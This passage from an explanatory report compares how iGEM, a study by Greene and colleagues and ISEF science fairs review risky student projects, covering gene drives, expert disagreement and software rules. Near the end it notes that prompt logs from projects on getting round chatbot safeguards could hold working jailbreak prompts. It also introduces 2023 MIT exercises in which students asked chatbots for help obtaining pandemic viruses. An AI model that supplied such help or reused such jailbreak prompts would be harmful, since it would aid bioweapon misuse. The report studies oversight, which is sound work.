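The committee spent a lot of time with the students and began drafting a policy before the event was over. Several members had already worked on gene drives elsewhere and knew the leading researchers, who reviewed the draft before iGEM published it in February 2017. Piers Millett, who directed safety and security for the competition, told Swetlitz that no country had laws on how people could use gene drives in the laboratory. iGEM instead adopted safeguards that researchers in the field had proposed in the journal *Science* in 2015.

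Under iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2017), teams may not use gene drives unless the committee grants an exception. To get one, a team must convince the committee that the project is safe, that nothing will leave the laboratory and that the students will follow the published safeguards. The team may not submit a working drive as a single part to iGEM's library, since other teams could then order it ready-made. Any DNA the team buys must be screened for regulated sequences. This screening would probably not have stopped the Minnesota students, who used nothing from the usual control lists.

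The largest addition is a compulsory conference call in which the students and their faculty adviser discuss their plans with at least one scientist who has run gene drive research and one current or former regulator who understands it. These experts suggest improvements, and the committee considers the revised plan before it decides. Teams must declare any intention to use a gene drive, and iGEM can disqualify a team that doesn't. Millett and colleagues admit that expert review is hard to extend to large numbers of projects because few people have the knowledge, and that relying on one person's judgement is risky because that person may be wrong.

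iGEM also had to define a gene drive. Millett and colleagues write that it chose a definition based on function so that new techniques would not make it out of date. The 2017 wording achieves this only partly. It begins with Cas9 and similar proteins in the genome of a sexually reproducing organism, much like the old entry on the White List, and then adds "the use of a drive to impact the progeny". The first part is broad enough to cover some ordinary genetic engineering, and the second part uses the word that it is supposed to define.

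All six mistaken gene drive declarations, three in 2017 and three in 2018, were made under this wording. Some of the teams were inserting a DNA-cutting protein at a random place in the genome, which does not produce a drive. Others were working with cells that pass nothing on to an organism's offspring. But a team that inserted the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 at a random place in the genome of a sexually reproducing organism would have met the first half of iGEM's definition exactly. At least some of these students may have read the rule correctly and been misled by its wording.

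iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2019) start from the purpose of a gene drive, which is "to bias the inheritance frequency of a genetic marker in an organism's progeny". The new text excludes random insertion, as well as cell lines that cannot reproduce sexually. The committee had finished this definition in November 2018 and put it on that year's website at once, because teams start planning their next project as soon as a season ends. The archived page from iGEM (2018) therefore shows a definition that did not exist when that year's teams were doing their work, while iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2018) still has the older wording. Anyone who studied the false declarations from the archived policy alone would wonder how the students could have been so confused.

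While writing their 2022 paper, Millett and colleagues noticed that readers could take the revised definition's list of techniques as complete and assume that a gene drive built another way was allowed. iGEM added the words "not limited to". The rules in iGEM (2021) still included the ban and its exceptions.

### Why teams stopped declaring gene drives

No team declared a gene drive project between the 2019 revision and the 2022 paper, although the 2019 to 2021 seasons had 952 team entries in total. Millett and colleagues also report that nobody had conducted gene drive research at iGEM since the Minnesota project, and they suggest three reasons. The policy sends a clear signal they call "no, but", meaning no unless a team makes a convincing case. It also creates extra work for teams proposing gene drives. iGEM raises the subject in training and in early conversations with teams, which may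 steer them towards something else.

The fall from three declarations a year to none is poor evidence for any of these. All six declarations were false alarms, and the 2019 definition excluded the two kinds of work that had caused them, so the clearer wording could have brought the number to zero even if the policy deterred no students.

The absence of real gene drive projects after 2016 is better evidence, but the comparison rests on one team. If students would otherwise have attempted one gene drive a year on average, the chance of seeing none in the five seasons from 2017 to 2021 would be less than 1%. If they would have attempted one every three years, the chance would be about one in five. A single project in 2016 is compatible with either rate. Students might also have stayed away because the Minnesota team had spent months on the work without assembling a drive, or because the pandemic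 closed many laboratories in 2020.

If the policy did put students off, each of the three explanations should have left different evidence. If the extra work deterred them, some teams would have asked about an exception and given up when they heard about the conference call. If early steering did, some teams would have mentioned gene drives in the spring and dropped them by summer. If the rule sent a clear signal, there might be no evidence, because students would have read it and chosen another topic without telling anyone. iGEM could look for the first two patterns in its correspondence with teams, but Millett and colleagues give no figures on either.

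Kathryn Almquist, one of the Minnesota students, told Swetlitz she was relieved they had not completed the drive, since "we are maybe not experienced enough". Her teammate Ajinkya Limkar said the controversy had motivated him further, and he thought the team might continue the following year. As far as the committee knows, no gene drive project followed at iGEM, but it is unclear whether the new policy changed the team's plans.

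Some teams may also have done gene drive work without declaring it, though deliberate concealment seems unlikely. Teams win prizes for what they put on their websites and in their presentations, so hiding a gene drive would not help them win, and a team caught doing so could be disqualified. Reviewers also now know what a gene drive is, which they may not have known in 2016.

More plausibly, students might not recognise that their project is a gene drive. They might combine several components without realising that together these form one, or interpret the exclusions broadly and conclude that they don't need to ask. Evans and Palmer point out that rules like iGEM's influence how researchers frame their work as well as which work they do. In 2017 and 2018, some teams declared projects that the committee did not consider gene drives. Three seasons without even a mistaken declaration suggest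 that teams in doubt may now be deciding for themselves. This saves the committee time but removes the margin for error that mistaken declarations provided.

This would be fairly easy to check, because the teams' websites are public. A gene drive specialist could search the 952 entries for the relevant proteins and organisms, then read the few dozen that match. If the specialist found no gene drives, the case for deterrence would be stronger, and if there were one or two, iGEM would learn how its reviewers had missed them.

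Deterrence has a drawback here, since the Minnesota students were trying to make gene drives safer. Esvelt advised that such students talk to an expert first, and the exception exists to let them do that and then continue. But as of the 2022 paper, no real gene drive project had gone through the process, so it is unknown whether the conference call would improve a project or whether the committee would ever approve one.

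## A study of whether experts and students agree on which projects are risky

iGEM's gene drive policy leaves the hardest decisions to experts. If experts judge the same project differently, a team's fate depends on who happens to review it. Daniel Greene, Tessa Alexanian and Megan Palmer investigated this in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, for which 18 people with experience of reviewing dual-use research and 49 students judged four past iGEM projects. The experts disagreed with one another about as much as the students did.

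### How the study worked

iGEM (2021) invited every team in that year's competition to take part. It told volunteers that reviewing all the projects would take about four and a half hours, and promised to use their answers in its safety programme. The experts came from a pool of past iGEM reviewers and other people who assess DURC. Everyone worked alone, between July and November 2021, and most people reviewed only some of the projects.

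For each project, a reviewer read four to eight pages condensed from the safety form that the team had filed with iGEM. The pages left out the team's name and iGEM's assessment. The reviewer then answered questions about what harm the project could do and how severe and likely that harm would be, along with similar questions about the benefits. Greene and colleagues adapted the questions from a US government guide for institutions that review DURC. Finally, the reviewer rated the project's overall risk from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

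The last task was to consider eight measures that iGEM could ask of the team:

- more training
- closer monitoring by iGEM
- better protection against accidents
- better protection against theft and misuse
- a check that countermeasures exist and work
- a plan for communicating the results responsibly
- a change to the experiments
- stopping the project

Reviewers chose one of four answers for each measure, from "not necessary" to saying the team should not continue without it. The researchers counted the two strongest answers as recommending the measure.

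A separate group of experts helped choose the four projects in a pilot survey. In the first, a 2019 team from Wageningen in the Netherlands worked on using insects to carry protective viruses to crops. The viruses attack bacteria that cause plant disease, but someone might adapt the method to spread harmful viruses. In the second, a 2017 team from Bielefeld worked on letting cells build proteins from ingredients they don't normally use. This could produce useful new proteins, but also new toxins, and it might help someone get past the checks that companies run on DNA orders.

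Students in Sydney engineered bacteria in 2019 to make psilocybin, the hallucinogen in magic mushrooms, so that researchers could study it more cheaply as a treatment for mental illness. The drug is illegal in many places, and someone could steal it from the laboratory. In the fourth project, called "Immune escape" in the study, a team at Shenzhen University in 2018 wanted to make a fungus better at killing cockroaches, partly by helping it get past the insects' immune defences. Someone might use the same methods to make another disease-causing organism more dangerous.

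US policy would not have required a formal review of any of the four, because none involves a listed microbe, toxin or type of experiment. The yeast gene drive similarly fell outside review requirements.

### How much the experts disagreed

On two of the projects, the experts' risk ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. One reviewer could therefore tell a team that its project was about as safe as a project can be, while another could tell it that the project was among the more worrying ones. Greene and colleagues had expected experts' ratings to vary less than students' because experts might share a body of knowledge, but they found no evidence that the ratings varied less. However, with only about ten experts for each project, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

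The experts also disagreed about which measures to recommend. On average, two randomly chosen experts who had reviewed the same project agreed on about 60% of the eight measures, which is close to what chance would produce. Experts recommended 2.43 of the eight measures on average, or about 30%. Two people who each picked measures at random at that rate would agree on about 58% of them, mostly because both would leave the same measure out.

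The experts' limited agreement came largely from the drastic measures. Pairs of experts agreed 81% of the time on whether to change or stop a project, because few of them wanted to do either. On the other six measures they agreed 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each measure. Organisers would use these six most often, because a reviewer with a mild concern is far more likely to ask for a communication plan than to stop a project.

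Reviewers who rated a project as riskier tended to recommend more measures, but the correlation was 0.49, so the risk ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the number of measures recommended. Two reviewers could agree on a project's risk and still give the team quite different instructions. According to the abstract for Greene's October 2022 presentation of *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* at Stanford, the purpose of the assessment is less clear if reviewers can't agree on the risk or if their recommendations don't depend much on it.

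Before seeing any projects, participants estimated what percentage of current synthetic biology research had the potential to be DURC. The experts' answers ranged from 3% to 100% and varied significantly more than the students' on this question, although the two groups' averages were almost the same (46% and 48%). Greene and colleagues think that the large majority of such research has little or no potential to be DURC. Participants had the official definition in front of them, so a definition alone evidently doesn't give reviewers a common standard.

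This is a problem for estimating missed projects by comparing the lists of two independent panels, because that method assumes every project on either list is dangerous. If one panel is merely stricter, the extra projects on its list may be false alarms, which would make the estimate too high.

### How the students differed

Students rated the projects about 0.6 points riskier than experts did. Most of the gap came from the psilocybin project.

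| Project | Experts' average rating | Students' average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 1.80 | 3.50 |
| Immune escape | 1.60 | 2.32 |
| All four projects | 2.32 | 2.93 |

If each project received a similar number of ratings, these figures imply that both groups gave the insect and protein projects an average of just under 3, so students were not more worried about every project. Greene and colleagues suggest that the two groups may have disagreed about whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use problem. If so, the largest disagreement in the study was partly about what "dual-use" means, and a sentence in the instructions could have removed that part.

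Students also recommended more measures, 3.61 per project on average. They especially favored training and checking countermeasures. Yet 29% of the students thought synthetic biologists are generally too cautious, while no expert did. One possible explanation is that the experts had seen promising projects fail more often, and so expected both less harm and less benefit from these four. They were less excited about the projects, scoring 2.57 on a five-point scale against the students' 3.38. The experts may also have known better how much delay a measure can cause. The study did not test either explanation.

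Students felt as confident in their ratings as experts did and said they understood the projects equally well, so an organiser can't identify experienced reviewers by asking people how sure they are. People who were excited about a project also didn't tend to rate it as less risky. That is mildly reassuring for events whose reviewers are enthusiasts for the field, though a study of this size could have missed a weak association.

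The students rated each project twice, once right after reading about it and again after answering the detailed questions about harms and benefits. Their average rating did not change. The researchers compared only averages, so some students may have raised their ratings while others lowered theirs. But if the students had been overlooking dangers that the questions brought to mind, the average should have gone up. This result gives no reason to think that filling in a longer form makes newcomers more alert to danger, though the form may still be useful because it gives reviewers more information. The experts rated each project only once, so it is unknown whether the questions changed their minds.

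### The near miss that looked least risky

The immune-escape project received the lowest risk ratings of the four. According to Greene and colleagues, it is also the only one iGEM counts as a near miss. That ranking appears to combine experts' and students' ratings. Among experts alone, the project's average was only slightly below that of the psilocybin project.

The team had thought about accidents. It planned to put the fungus in a trap box and designed a genetic "suicide system" in case the fungus escaped. Its safety page, which iGEM keeps online, also covers lab coats, emergency showers and waste, but not misuse. The page includes a paragraph about the success of "our self-repairing concrete", which was presumably left over from another project, since this one was about cockroaches, and apparently nobody who read the page had it corrected.

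According to Wiki FKKT's *Cockroach terminator*, a page on a university wiki, the team won the prize for best manufacturing project and was second runner-up for the grand prize. Judges can evidently rate a project highly even when its potential for misuse goes unaddressed.

iGEM may already have had a rule that applied, as with the yeast gene drive. In 2018 it required teams to ask permission before using proteins that help a pathogen evade the immune system. It is unclear whether the team asked, or whether anyone counted a fungus that infects only insects as a pathogen. The fungus was in risk group 1, so the students could use it freely.

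iGEM's White List for the next year closed the gap in two ways. Teams now needed permission for experiments likely to make a human, plant or animal pathogen more hazardous, whatever organisms and parts they used. They also needed permission to use any spore-forming fungus, even one in risk group 1. The second change would certainly cover a repeat of the cockroach project. The activities that need permission also include giving organisms the ability to damage electronics, the danger the Bielefeld students noticed in their own work in 2018.

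The reviewers in the study may have been right that the project was not very dangerous, even though their judgement resembles the mistake iGEM made in 2018. A fungus that kills cockroaches is very different from one that kills people, and an expert could recognise that the methods might be misused and still consider misuse unlikely.

It is also possible that the reviewers relied on what the team told them. The pages they read were condensed from the team's own safety form, and this team did not address dual use. The Wageningen and Bielefeld teams had consulted experts about their projects' risks, so their forms may well have described more possible harms. If reviewers give higher risk ratings to teams that describe dangers candidly, projects from the teams that have thought least about misuse will tend to look safest. Greene and colleagues did not test this, but it would be easy to do so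 by giving half the reviewers a form with its section on misuse and the other half the same form without it.

### How many reviewers it takes to include an objector

Two of the eight experts who gave an opinion on the insect project would have stopped it, and one of eight would have stopped the psilocybin project. No expert wanted to stop either of the other two projects. US policy requires at least five reviewers on the committees that assess dual-use research of concern (DURC), and Greene and colleagues calculated how often such a committee would include nobody who wanted to stop the project.

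If a quarter of all experts would stop the insect project, a committee of five randomly chosen experts has a 23.7% chance (0.75^5) of including no one who would stop it. If an eighth would stop the psilocybin project, the chance is 51.3% (0.875^5), so about half of all five-person committees would discuss that project without a member who thought it should stop. Discussion might make this worse, because people who already agree tend to become more certain when they talk. Greene and colleagues mention anecdotal reports that real committees approve nearly everything.

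The same calculation shows how many reviewers a panel needs for at least a 95% chance of including an objector. If *p* is the share of experts who would object, the panel needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* is at most 0.05. The insect project needs 11 reviewers, because the chance of having no objector is 5.6% with 10 reviewers and 4.2% with 11. The psilocybin project needs 23 reviewers.

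These numbers hold only if the eight experts are typical of all experts, the organiser chooses reviewers at random, and reviewers who object say so. Organisers usually invite people they know, who may think alike, so their panels may lack an objector more often than the formula predicts. Deliberately choosing people with different backgrounds could have the opposite effect.

The first assumption is the weakest. When two people out of eight object, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 3% to 65%, so the number of reviewers needed could be anywhere from three to about a hundred. The unanimity on the other two projects is equally uncertain. If one expert in five would have stopped the immune-escape project, a group of eight would include none of them about one time in six. The calculation therefore shows that small panels can easily miss a fairly common opinion, but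 its figures of 11 and 23 are too uncertain for an organiser to use as targets.

Even if a panel includes an objector, it may not stop the project. Suppose the members vote without changing their minds, and each has a one-in-four chance of wanting to stop the insect project. A majority of a five-person panel would vote to stop it about 10% of the time. With 11 members, this falls to about 3%, even though the larger panel is more likely to include an objector.

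An organiser who wants to benefit from a larger panel could instead let any one reviewer send a project for a second look, but this would cause more false alarms. If each reviewer independently objects to 5% of harmless projects, a panel of five would send 23% of them for a second look, and a panel of 11 would send 43%.

Large panels also take a lot of time. iGEM's estimate of four and a half hours for four projects comes to a little over an hour each. At that rate, having 11 people read every entry at a hackathon with 70 projects would take about 870 hours, or a week of full-time work for 22 people. It would make more sense for one or two people to read everything and a larger group to read only the doubtful cases, though the larger group wouldn't see a project that the first readers wrongly considered harmless.

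### How much weight the results can bear

None of the four projects is known to have caused harm, and there is no agreed measure of how much harm each could have caused. The study can therefore show that experts disagree, but not which of them were right or whether experts were right more often than students. It also can't separate factual disagreements from differences in values. Two experts might agree on what could happen but differ in how much risk they would accept for a cheaper medicine.

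Several features of the study probably exaggerated the disagreement. Members of real committees can discuss projects, share what they know and question the researchers. Several reviewers wrote that they had too little information to judge some projects, and different guesses about the missing facts would lead to different ratings. The projects were also borderline cases, because iGEM bans the most dangerous work and the pilot survey was meant to select projects that raised some concern. Experts would presumably agree more about clearly dangerous projects, such as culturing smallpox, and clearly harmless ones, such as making bacteria smell of bananas.

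However, combining the four answers about each measure into two may have hidden some disagreement. An expert who would seriously consider a measure and one who would not let the team continue without it both count as recommending it. The survey answers are public as *Greene et al. 2025 data* (2025), so others can check how much disagreement was hidden.

The samples were also small, so the study had a good chance of detecting a difference between experts and students only if it was at least 0.9 points on the five-point risk scale. Some participants also seem not to have finished. With at least 8 experts and 27 students assessing each project, there should have been 140 or more assessments, but the published totals for recommended measures come from 100.

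Students who volunteered to spend hours assessing risk probably cared about it more than most. All the experts came from the United States, Canada or Europe, while the students came from every inhabited continent except Australia, so some of the differences between the groups may reflect culture or language rather than experience. Some of the experts may also have reviewed the same projects for iGEM, and removing team names would have done little to stop them from recognizing a project as distinctive as the prize-winning one on a cockroach fungus.

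These problems don't make it likely that experts agree closely about borderline projects. Agreement about measures was close to chance, so discussion and extra information would have to raise it to near consensus to explain away the results. A study could test whether they do by giving the same projects to several real committees.

### Proposed remedies

Greene and colleagues suggest giving reviewers more facts, such as how often similar projects succeed, how much each measure would burden the team, and how many people have the skill and desire to misuse the results. This would help if experts disagree because they are guessing at different facts. Defining the scope of the review more clearly would take even less effort and, judging by the psilocybin ratings, could matter a good deal.

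They would also have reviewers explain what exactly could be harmed and how. An organiser can learn from a rating of 4 that someone is worried, but an explanation such as "A thief could take the drug from the freezer" also shows what to fix and lets another reviewer check whether the freezer has a lock. The students' unchanged ratings are a reason not to expect much from simply asking more questions, but a written explanation can settle a disagreement even if writing it changes nobody's mind, because others can check it.

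Another proposal is that committee members should first consider a project alone, then each present their full view before any discussion. This makes it harder for the most confident or senior person to set the direction, and it prevents members from quietly dropping their objections. It doesn't help if nobody on the panel has noticed the problem. General research on group decisions supports the procedure, though this study didn't provide evidence for it. It takes almost no effort, which is a good enough reason for an organiser to adopt it.

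Where experts agree, organisers can turn their opinion into a rule and save the reviewers' time. For instance, reviewers recommended better security for the psilocybin project more than 80% of the time, so organisers could require it for teams working with psychoactive drugs unless they apply for an exception.

Differences in how much risk people will accept are harder to remove. Greene and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which sets a level of risk low enough for practically everyone to accept, then requires whatever precautions are needed to stay below it. They admit that the risk of misuse is much harder to model than the risk of a power plant accident. A threshold is of little use if reviewers can't tell whether a project exceeds it, although trying to apply one might show them where they disagree.

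A more practical idea is to make precautions so easy that reviewers don't need to agree on the risk. A reviewer who thinks a project is dangerous and one who thinks it is harmless can still agree that the students should spend an hour planning what to publish. Reviewers in the study recommended a communication plan in 58 of 100 assessments. They do need to settle their disagreement before stopping a project, because that is a serious burden.

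Greene and colleagues suggest studying whether less experienced people could do some of the reviewing, perhaps by sorting out which projects need an expert, though they warn that it would be premature to dispense with experts. The students' higher ratings are an advantage in this role, since wasting some of an expert's time on a safe project is better than letting a dangerous one through. But the students' extra caution was mostly about an illegal drug, which is an easy danger to recognise. They gave the immune-escape project an average rating of 2.32, well below the psilocybin project, so a first reader with their views might not have passed it on to an expert.

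## How school science fairs approve hazardous projects

School science fairs rely heavily on written rules, which can prevent some disagreements among reviewers about risk. The Society for Science, a US non-profit, runs the Regeneron International Science and Engineering Fair (ISEF), a yearly contest for high school students. Finalists qualify by winning at an affiliated fair. The Society's *ISEF 2026 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists 365 affiliated fairs in more than 60 countries, regions and territories. All of them must follow ISEF's rules, so these also cover the many students who never reach the final. A project may include up to 12 months of research by one student or a team of up to three.

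### Which projects need approval

The Society for Science's *International Rules for Pre-College Science Research* (2026) set out which projects need a committee's approval before any experiment.

| What the project involves | Who must approve it in advance |
|---|---|
| Human participants | Institutional Review Board |
| Vertebrate animals | Scientific Review Committee, or a research institution's animal committee |
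| Microbes, engineered DNA, tissue or body fluids | Scientific Review Committee, or a research institution's own committee |
| Hazardous chemicals, activities or devices | Usually nobody, but the student and a supervisor must assess the risk |
| Only software, which nobody but its author tests | Nobody |

Exceptions include watching animals without disturbing them and fermenting baker's yeast. These rules let a project go ahead unless it falls into a listed category, whereas iGEM teams must ask about anything that isn't on the White List.

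A Scientific Review Committee has at least three members, including an educator and a biomedical scientist with a graduate degree. An Institutional Review Board, which reviews research on people, needs an educator, a school administrator and a medical or mental health professional, and all three must sign. A student's relatives, sponsor and supervisors may not sit on a committee that reviews that student's project. Neither committee has to include anyone who knows about computers.

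Each student also has an adult sponsor, often a teacher, who discusses the risks with the student and signs a checklist. For riskier work, a qualified scientist with a relevant doctorate or long experience must certify that they approved the plan before the experiment and will supervise it. If the scientist can't be there, a direct supervisor, who needs no advanced degree, signs a promise to watch the work. Most of these adults at ISEF make their commitments before the work starts, whereas iGEM has a senior scientist confirm, near the end of the season, what the team did.

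Science fairs ban some work even if a committee would approve it. Students may not grow microbes at home, even harmless ones, or copy DNA that codes for toxins. They may not work above biosafety level 2, the second of four levels of laboratory precautions. They also may not run experiments designed to kill a vertebrate or distill alcohol to drink. Students may work on gene drives only at a research institution whose biosafety committee has approved the project. The words "gene drives" appear in the rule, so students like those at Minnesota could hardly have missed it.

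### A bacterial project from plan to final

Suppose a student wants to know whether wiping the school's door handles with lemon juice leaves fewer bacteria on them. She plans to swab the handles before and after, rub the swabs on plates of nutrient jelly, and count the colonies that grow.

A student who wants to grow bacteria starts by writing a research plan that covers her procedure, the risks and how she will dispose of the plates. She and a sponsor, such as her biology teacher, then have to work out which approvals the project needs, so the system begins with self-declaration. An online tool turns answers about the project into a list of forms. The declaration is also easier than iGEM's, because a student knows whether she is growing bacteria, while many iGEM students didn't know what "dual use" meant.

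The teacher ticks "microorganisms" on the checklist, so someone must fill in a risk assessment covering the source of the bacteria, the precautions, the student's training and the disposal. The bacteria on the door handles are unidentified, so the biosafety level depends on whether the student opens the plates. If they stay sealed, the project is at level 1, and a trained supervisor can oversee it in a school laboratory. Opening one, for example to move a colony to a fresh plate, raises the project to level 2, which requires a better-equipped laboratory and a qualified scientist. The student decides to count the colonies through the lid, which keeps the project at level 1.

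The rule is easier to apply consistently than the open-ended ratings in the study by Greene and colleagues, because two reviewers who disagree about how dangerous the bacteria are can still agree on whether a plate is open. Reviewers can be less sure of a laboratory's biosafety level. According to the Society for Science's *ISEF Rules FAQ*, no outside agency certifies laboratories at levels 1 and 2, so schools assess their own with a checklist.

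The student and a parent sign the approval form and send it to the committee. The Society for Science's *Operational Guidelines for Scientific Review Committees (SRC) and Institutional Review Boards (IRB)* (2024) ask committees to process requests within two weeks. Members may read projects separately, but the whole committee should meet if there is a serious problem. A committee that turns a project down should list its reasons and suggest changes, and the student can then resubmit.

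Local deadlines may matter more than the two weeks. SCVSEFA (2026), which runs a regional fair in California, sets a deadline of November 13 for projects that need advance approval and January 8 for all others. The door-handle student's deadline would be eight weeks earlier than that of a classmate whose project needs no approval.

She may collect data only after the committee's chair signs and dates the form. If she later decides to open the plates, she must stop and get the new plan approved. When she finishes counting, she sterilises the plates under supervision.

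The regional fair's committee then checks every project, including those that needed no advance approval. At the University of New Mexico, a biosafety reviewer uses UNM's *Pre-Regional Competition Project Biosafety Review Checklist* (2014) to record whether the laboratory was suitable, the student was trained, any approval the laboratory needed came before the work, and the project may advance. If there is a state or national fair, its committee also checks the project. The student can't change her methods after competing, so each committee reviews the same experiment.

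At the final, ISEF's own committee reads all the research plans and forms, may interview students, and has the last word on who can compete. The student has to leave her plates at home and show photographs instead, because ISEF doesn't allow living organisms in the exhibition hall.

### When approval is missing or late

A student who starts a project without approval can't fix this by getting approval afterwards. The Society for Science's *Reasons for Failing to Qualify at ISEF* begins with research on people, animals or microbes that lacked advance approval. It also includes growing microbes at home and opening plates of unknown microbes in a level 1 laboratory, which is what the door-handle student was tempted to do. For work at a research institution, the fair's committee can sign after the project begins if the institution's own board approved it beforehand.

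A fair's committee can overrule a school's board if it decides that the board put participants in danger by wrongly approving a project. The project may then be excluded from the competition because of the adults' mistake, even though the student collected every signature.

Minor mistakes are easier to fix, and the Society for Science's *Scientific Integrity* page says finalists will get several chances to correct paperwork errors. Some students evidently miss even the simplest rules, since growing bacteria at home is the first item on SCVSEFA's list of frequent violations.

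Reviewers rely heavily on dates. UNC Charlotte's *Instructions for completing MANDATORY ISEF Forms*, written for a regional fair in North Carolina, tells students that three of the forms must be dated before the experiment starts. Dates are easy to check but also easy to fake. In an exchange on the ARASE website, from the years when Intel sponsored ISEF, the ISEF committee said it had stopped requiring one signature to predate the experiment because many students were away at summer programmes without their teachers and felt that the rule forced them to falsify the date.

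The adult sponsor must once again complete the checklist before the experiment. Collecting signatures online can make backdating harder, and the current rules recommend time-stamped digital signatures.

### Breaches found at the last check

The *Regeneron ISEF 2025 Scientific Integrity Report* (2025), the Society for Science's first such report, covers 1,334 projects submitted by students from 361 fairs. The committee approved 1,304, and 10 failed to qualify. The Society doesn't explain why those 10 failed or what happened to the other 20, some of which may have been withdrawn.

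All 10 projects should already have passed the final review at an affiliated fair, so by the last committee's standard, earlier reviewers let through at least one ineligible project in every 133. This isn't the rate of missed hazards, because a project can also fail for plagiarism or for having too many team members. If any of the 10 were hazardous, the last check came too late to protect anyone. A student who opened a culture plate in December would have breathed in whatever was on it months before the check in May, so disqualifying her could only deter others.

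The committee also sent 463 emails about 318 finalists asking for missing forms or clarification, and it scheduled 60 interviews, mostly about biosafety conditions or the use of human participants. Only 10 projects failed, so most of the interviews must have ended without a failure. The interviews took about 20 minutes each, or a little over 20 hours in total, which seems a short time to resolve doubts raised by the forms.

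Interviews and emails can't reveal much about a student who fills in the forms convincingly but falsely. The Society for Science (2024) says that in 2024 it received allegations about a project's integrity only after announcing that the project had won one of the fair's $50,000 awards. The student withdrew the project and declined the awards. The allegations didn't involve any hazard, but the project had passed every review.

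In 2025 the Society for Science received allegations, mostly from rival competitors, against 17 projects. It found too little evidence to remove anyone from the competition. After the fair, it revoked the finalist status of three students for breaking its ethics or conduct rules, one of them for cyberbullying.

Figures from the affiliated fairs would be more informative, because most hazardous plans first reach a committee there. The Society for Science should already have these figures, since it won't renew a fair's affiliation until the fair reports how many projects its committee examined, approved and failed, with reasons. The Society doesn't appear to publish the totals. Its *Common Scientific Review Committee (SRC) Problems* uses these reports to list ten problems, but gives no numbers. Incomplete paperwork is first on the list, unsafe handling of bacteria and moulds is fifth, and failure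 to get advance approval is seventh.

Totals would also need sorting by reason for failure. LISEF, a regional fair, can fail a project because the student did level 2 work in a level 1 laboratory, or because the link to the student's video doesn't work. A count of failures also leaves out plans that a committee corrected before the student began, which are probably the system's most valuable catches.

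### Paperwork and participation

Nobody seems to have measured how many students these rules deter. The current rules and forms from the Society for Science run to 44 pages, which is a reason to suspect that they deter some students, but we can't estimate how many from the page count.

The 2024 guidelines for committees include hazardous chemicals among the subjects that need advance review, but the 2026–27 rules generally require only a risk assessment with a supervisor, which could confuse even a careful teacher.

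Finding a trained supervisor and a suitable laboratory may be a greater burden than the forms. Every project needs five documents, and the door-handle project adds only one or two. In SCVSEFA's region, the student also needs a plan by mid-November. She isn't allowed to grow the bacteria at home, so she can't do the project if her school has no laboratory and no other laboratory will take her. The rules may therefore exclude students at poorly equipped schools more often than students put off by the paperwork.

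As at iGEM, entry figures don't show whether the paperwork deters students. The Science Talent Search, another contest that the Society for Science runs, had 2,612 entrants in 2026. The Society's *Regeneron Science Talent Search 2026 Finalists* (2026) describes this as the largest pool since 1967, but a top prize of $250,000 could attract many students even if they dislike the paperwork.

One of ISEF's rules could help show whether needing approval changes what students do. A student who is the only person to test her app usually needs no approval, but if two friends try it, she needs approval from the Institutional Review Board. If this requirement puts students off, app projects at ISEF should have a single tester more often than similar projects at contests without the rule. This would matter even if nobody left the fair, because an app that only its author has tried is poorly tested.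 The Society has some of the relevant data, since every finalist must state whether the project involved human participants.

### Software and AI projects

ISEF accepts the kind of work that AI safety hackathons produce. Software Design, one of its 22 categories, includes cybersecurity, and machine learning comes under Robotics and Intelligent Machines. Students with these projects file the same five documents as everyone else and generally need advance approval only if other people test the program or the data could identify someone.

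Fairs do enforce the rule about testers. The Society for Science's *Common Reasons Projects Fail to Qualify* (2026), which covers the Science Talent Search, lists testing software on people, or collecting their feedback on it, without a board's approval. But the rule protects the testers, not the public. If a student wanted to test whether a chatbot could change her classmates' political opinions, the board would consider whether the experiment might upset them, but it would have no duty to consider what a stranger could do with a persuasive chatbot.

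The students who wrote the library script would attract even less attention. If they tested it on a mock library on their own laptop, the project would involve no people, animals, microbes or chemicals, so nothing on the sponsor's checklist would require advance approval. The Society for Science recommends a risk assessment form for every project, and both this form and the research plan have space for the project's risks. A thoughtful student might use that space to explain that borrowers could abuse the script. However, unlike iGEM's safety form, none of these forms has a question about whether someone else could misuse the results.

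The regional committee would see the project after the work was finished. It must look for evidence that the student has assessed the risks properly, so an alert member could object. But the only scientist it must include is a biomedical one, and nothing in the paperwork would indicate the danger. Stopping a harmful program would therefore depend on an unusually candid student or alert reviewer.

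A few rules do limit the harm that software can cause. Students must obey the law, so attacking the real library's system without permission could get them disqualified. They may not publish a medical diagnostic app without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. This seems to be the only rule against releasing a program. ISEF also bans web addresses, QR codes and disks from the booths, which makes it harder to hand out a script at the fair. But that rule seems to be aimed at self-promotion, and the student can still put the script online.

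The rules treat lab work and software most differently in biology. A student needs a committee's signature before growing bacteria from a door handle, but not before using public data to train a model that predicts which changes would make a toxin stronger, as long as nobody else tests the model. The rules exist mainly to protect the student, human participants, animals and the environment, so they concentrate on what a student physically handles and whom the experiment affects.

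The Society for Science's recently added rules about AI deal with who did the work. Its *Final Changes for 2026-2027* (2026) lets students use generative AI if they acknowledge it, but they may not use it to write the research plan, abstract or poster. Its *Use of generative AI to support a research project* (2025) gives advice on acceptable uses, which the Society adapted from a table for history teaching.

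One of the new requirements is that students who used generative AI attach a log of their prompts and the model's responses. A reviewer who read the log might happen to notice a request for malicious code. But students can hand it in after the work is done, and those who no longer have access to it may write a summary instead. If the project was about getting round a chatbot's safeguards, the log could also contain prompts that still work. The fair would then have an information hazard in its files and need to decide who may read it.

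Youth Science Canada comes closer to asking about misuse. In its *Guidelines for using Generative AI in STEM Projects*, which a regional fair in Canada has published, it tells students who use generative AI to address the tool's potential misuse and discuss what they did about it. This covers misuse of the AI tool but not of the student's own results, so a student could comply by promising not to let a chatbot write her conclusions.

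## The 2023 MIT exercises in which students asked chatbots about pandemic viruses

In two short exercises at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2023, students asked chatbots for help in obtaining a pandemic virus, so that researchers could see how much help they got. The organisers chose the dangerous question themselves, so they could plan what to do with the answers, unlike at an open hackathon, where teams choose their own topics. Kevin Esvelt, the gene drive researcher who had advised iGEM, helped to devise both exercises.

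### An hour in a classroom

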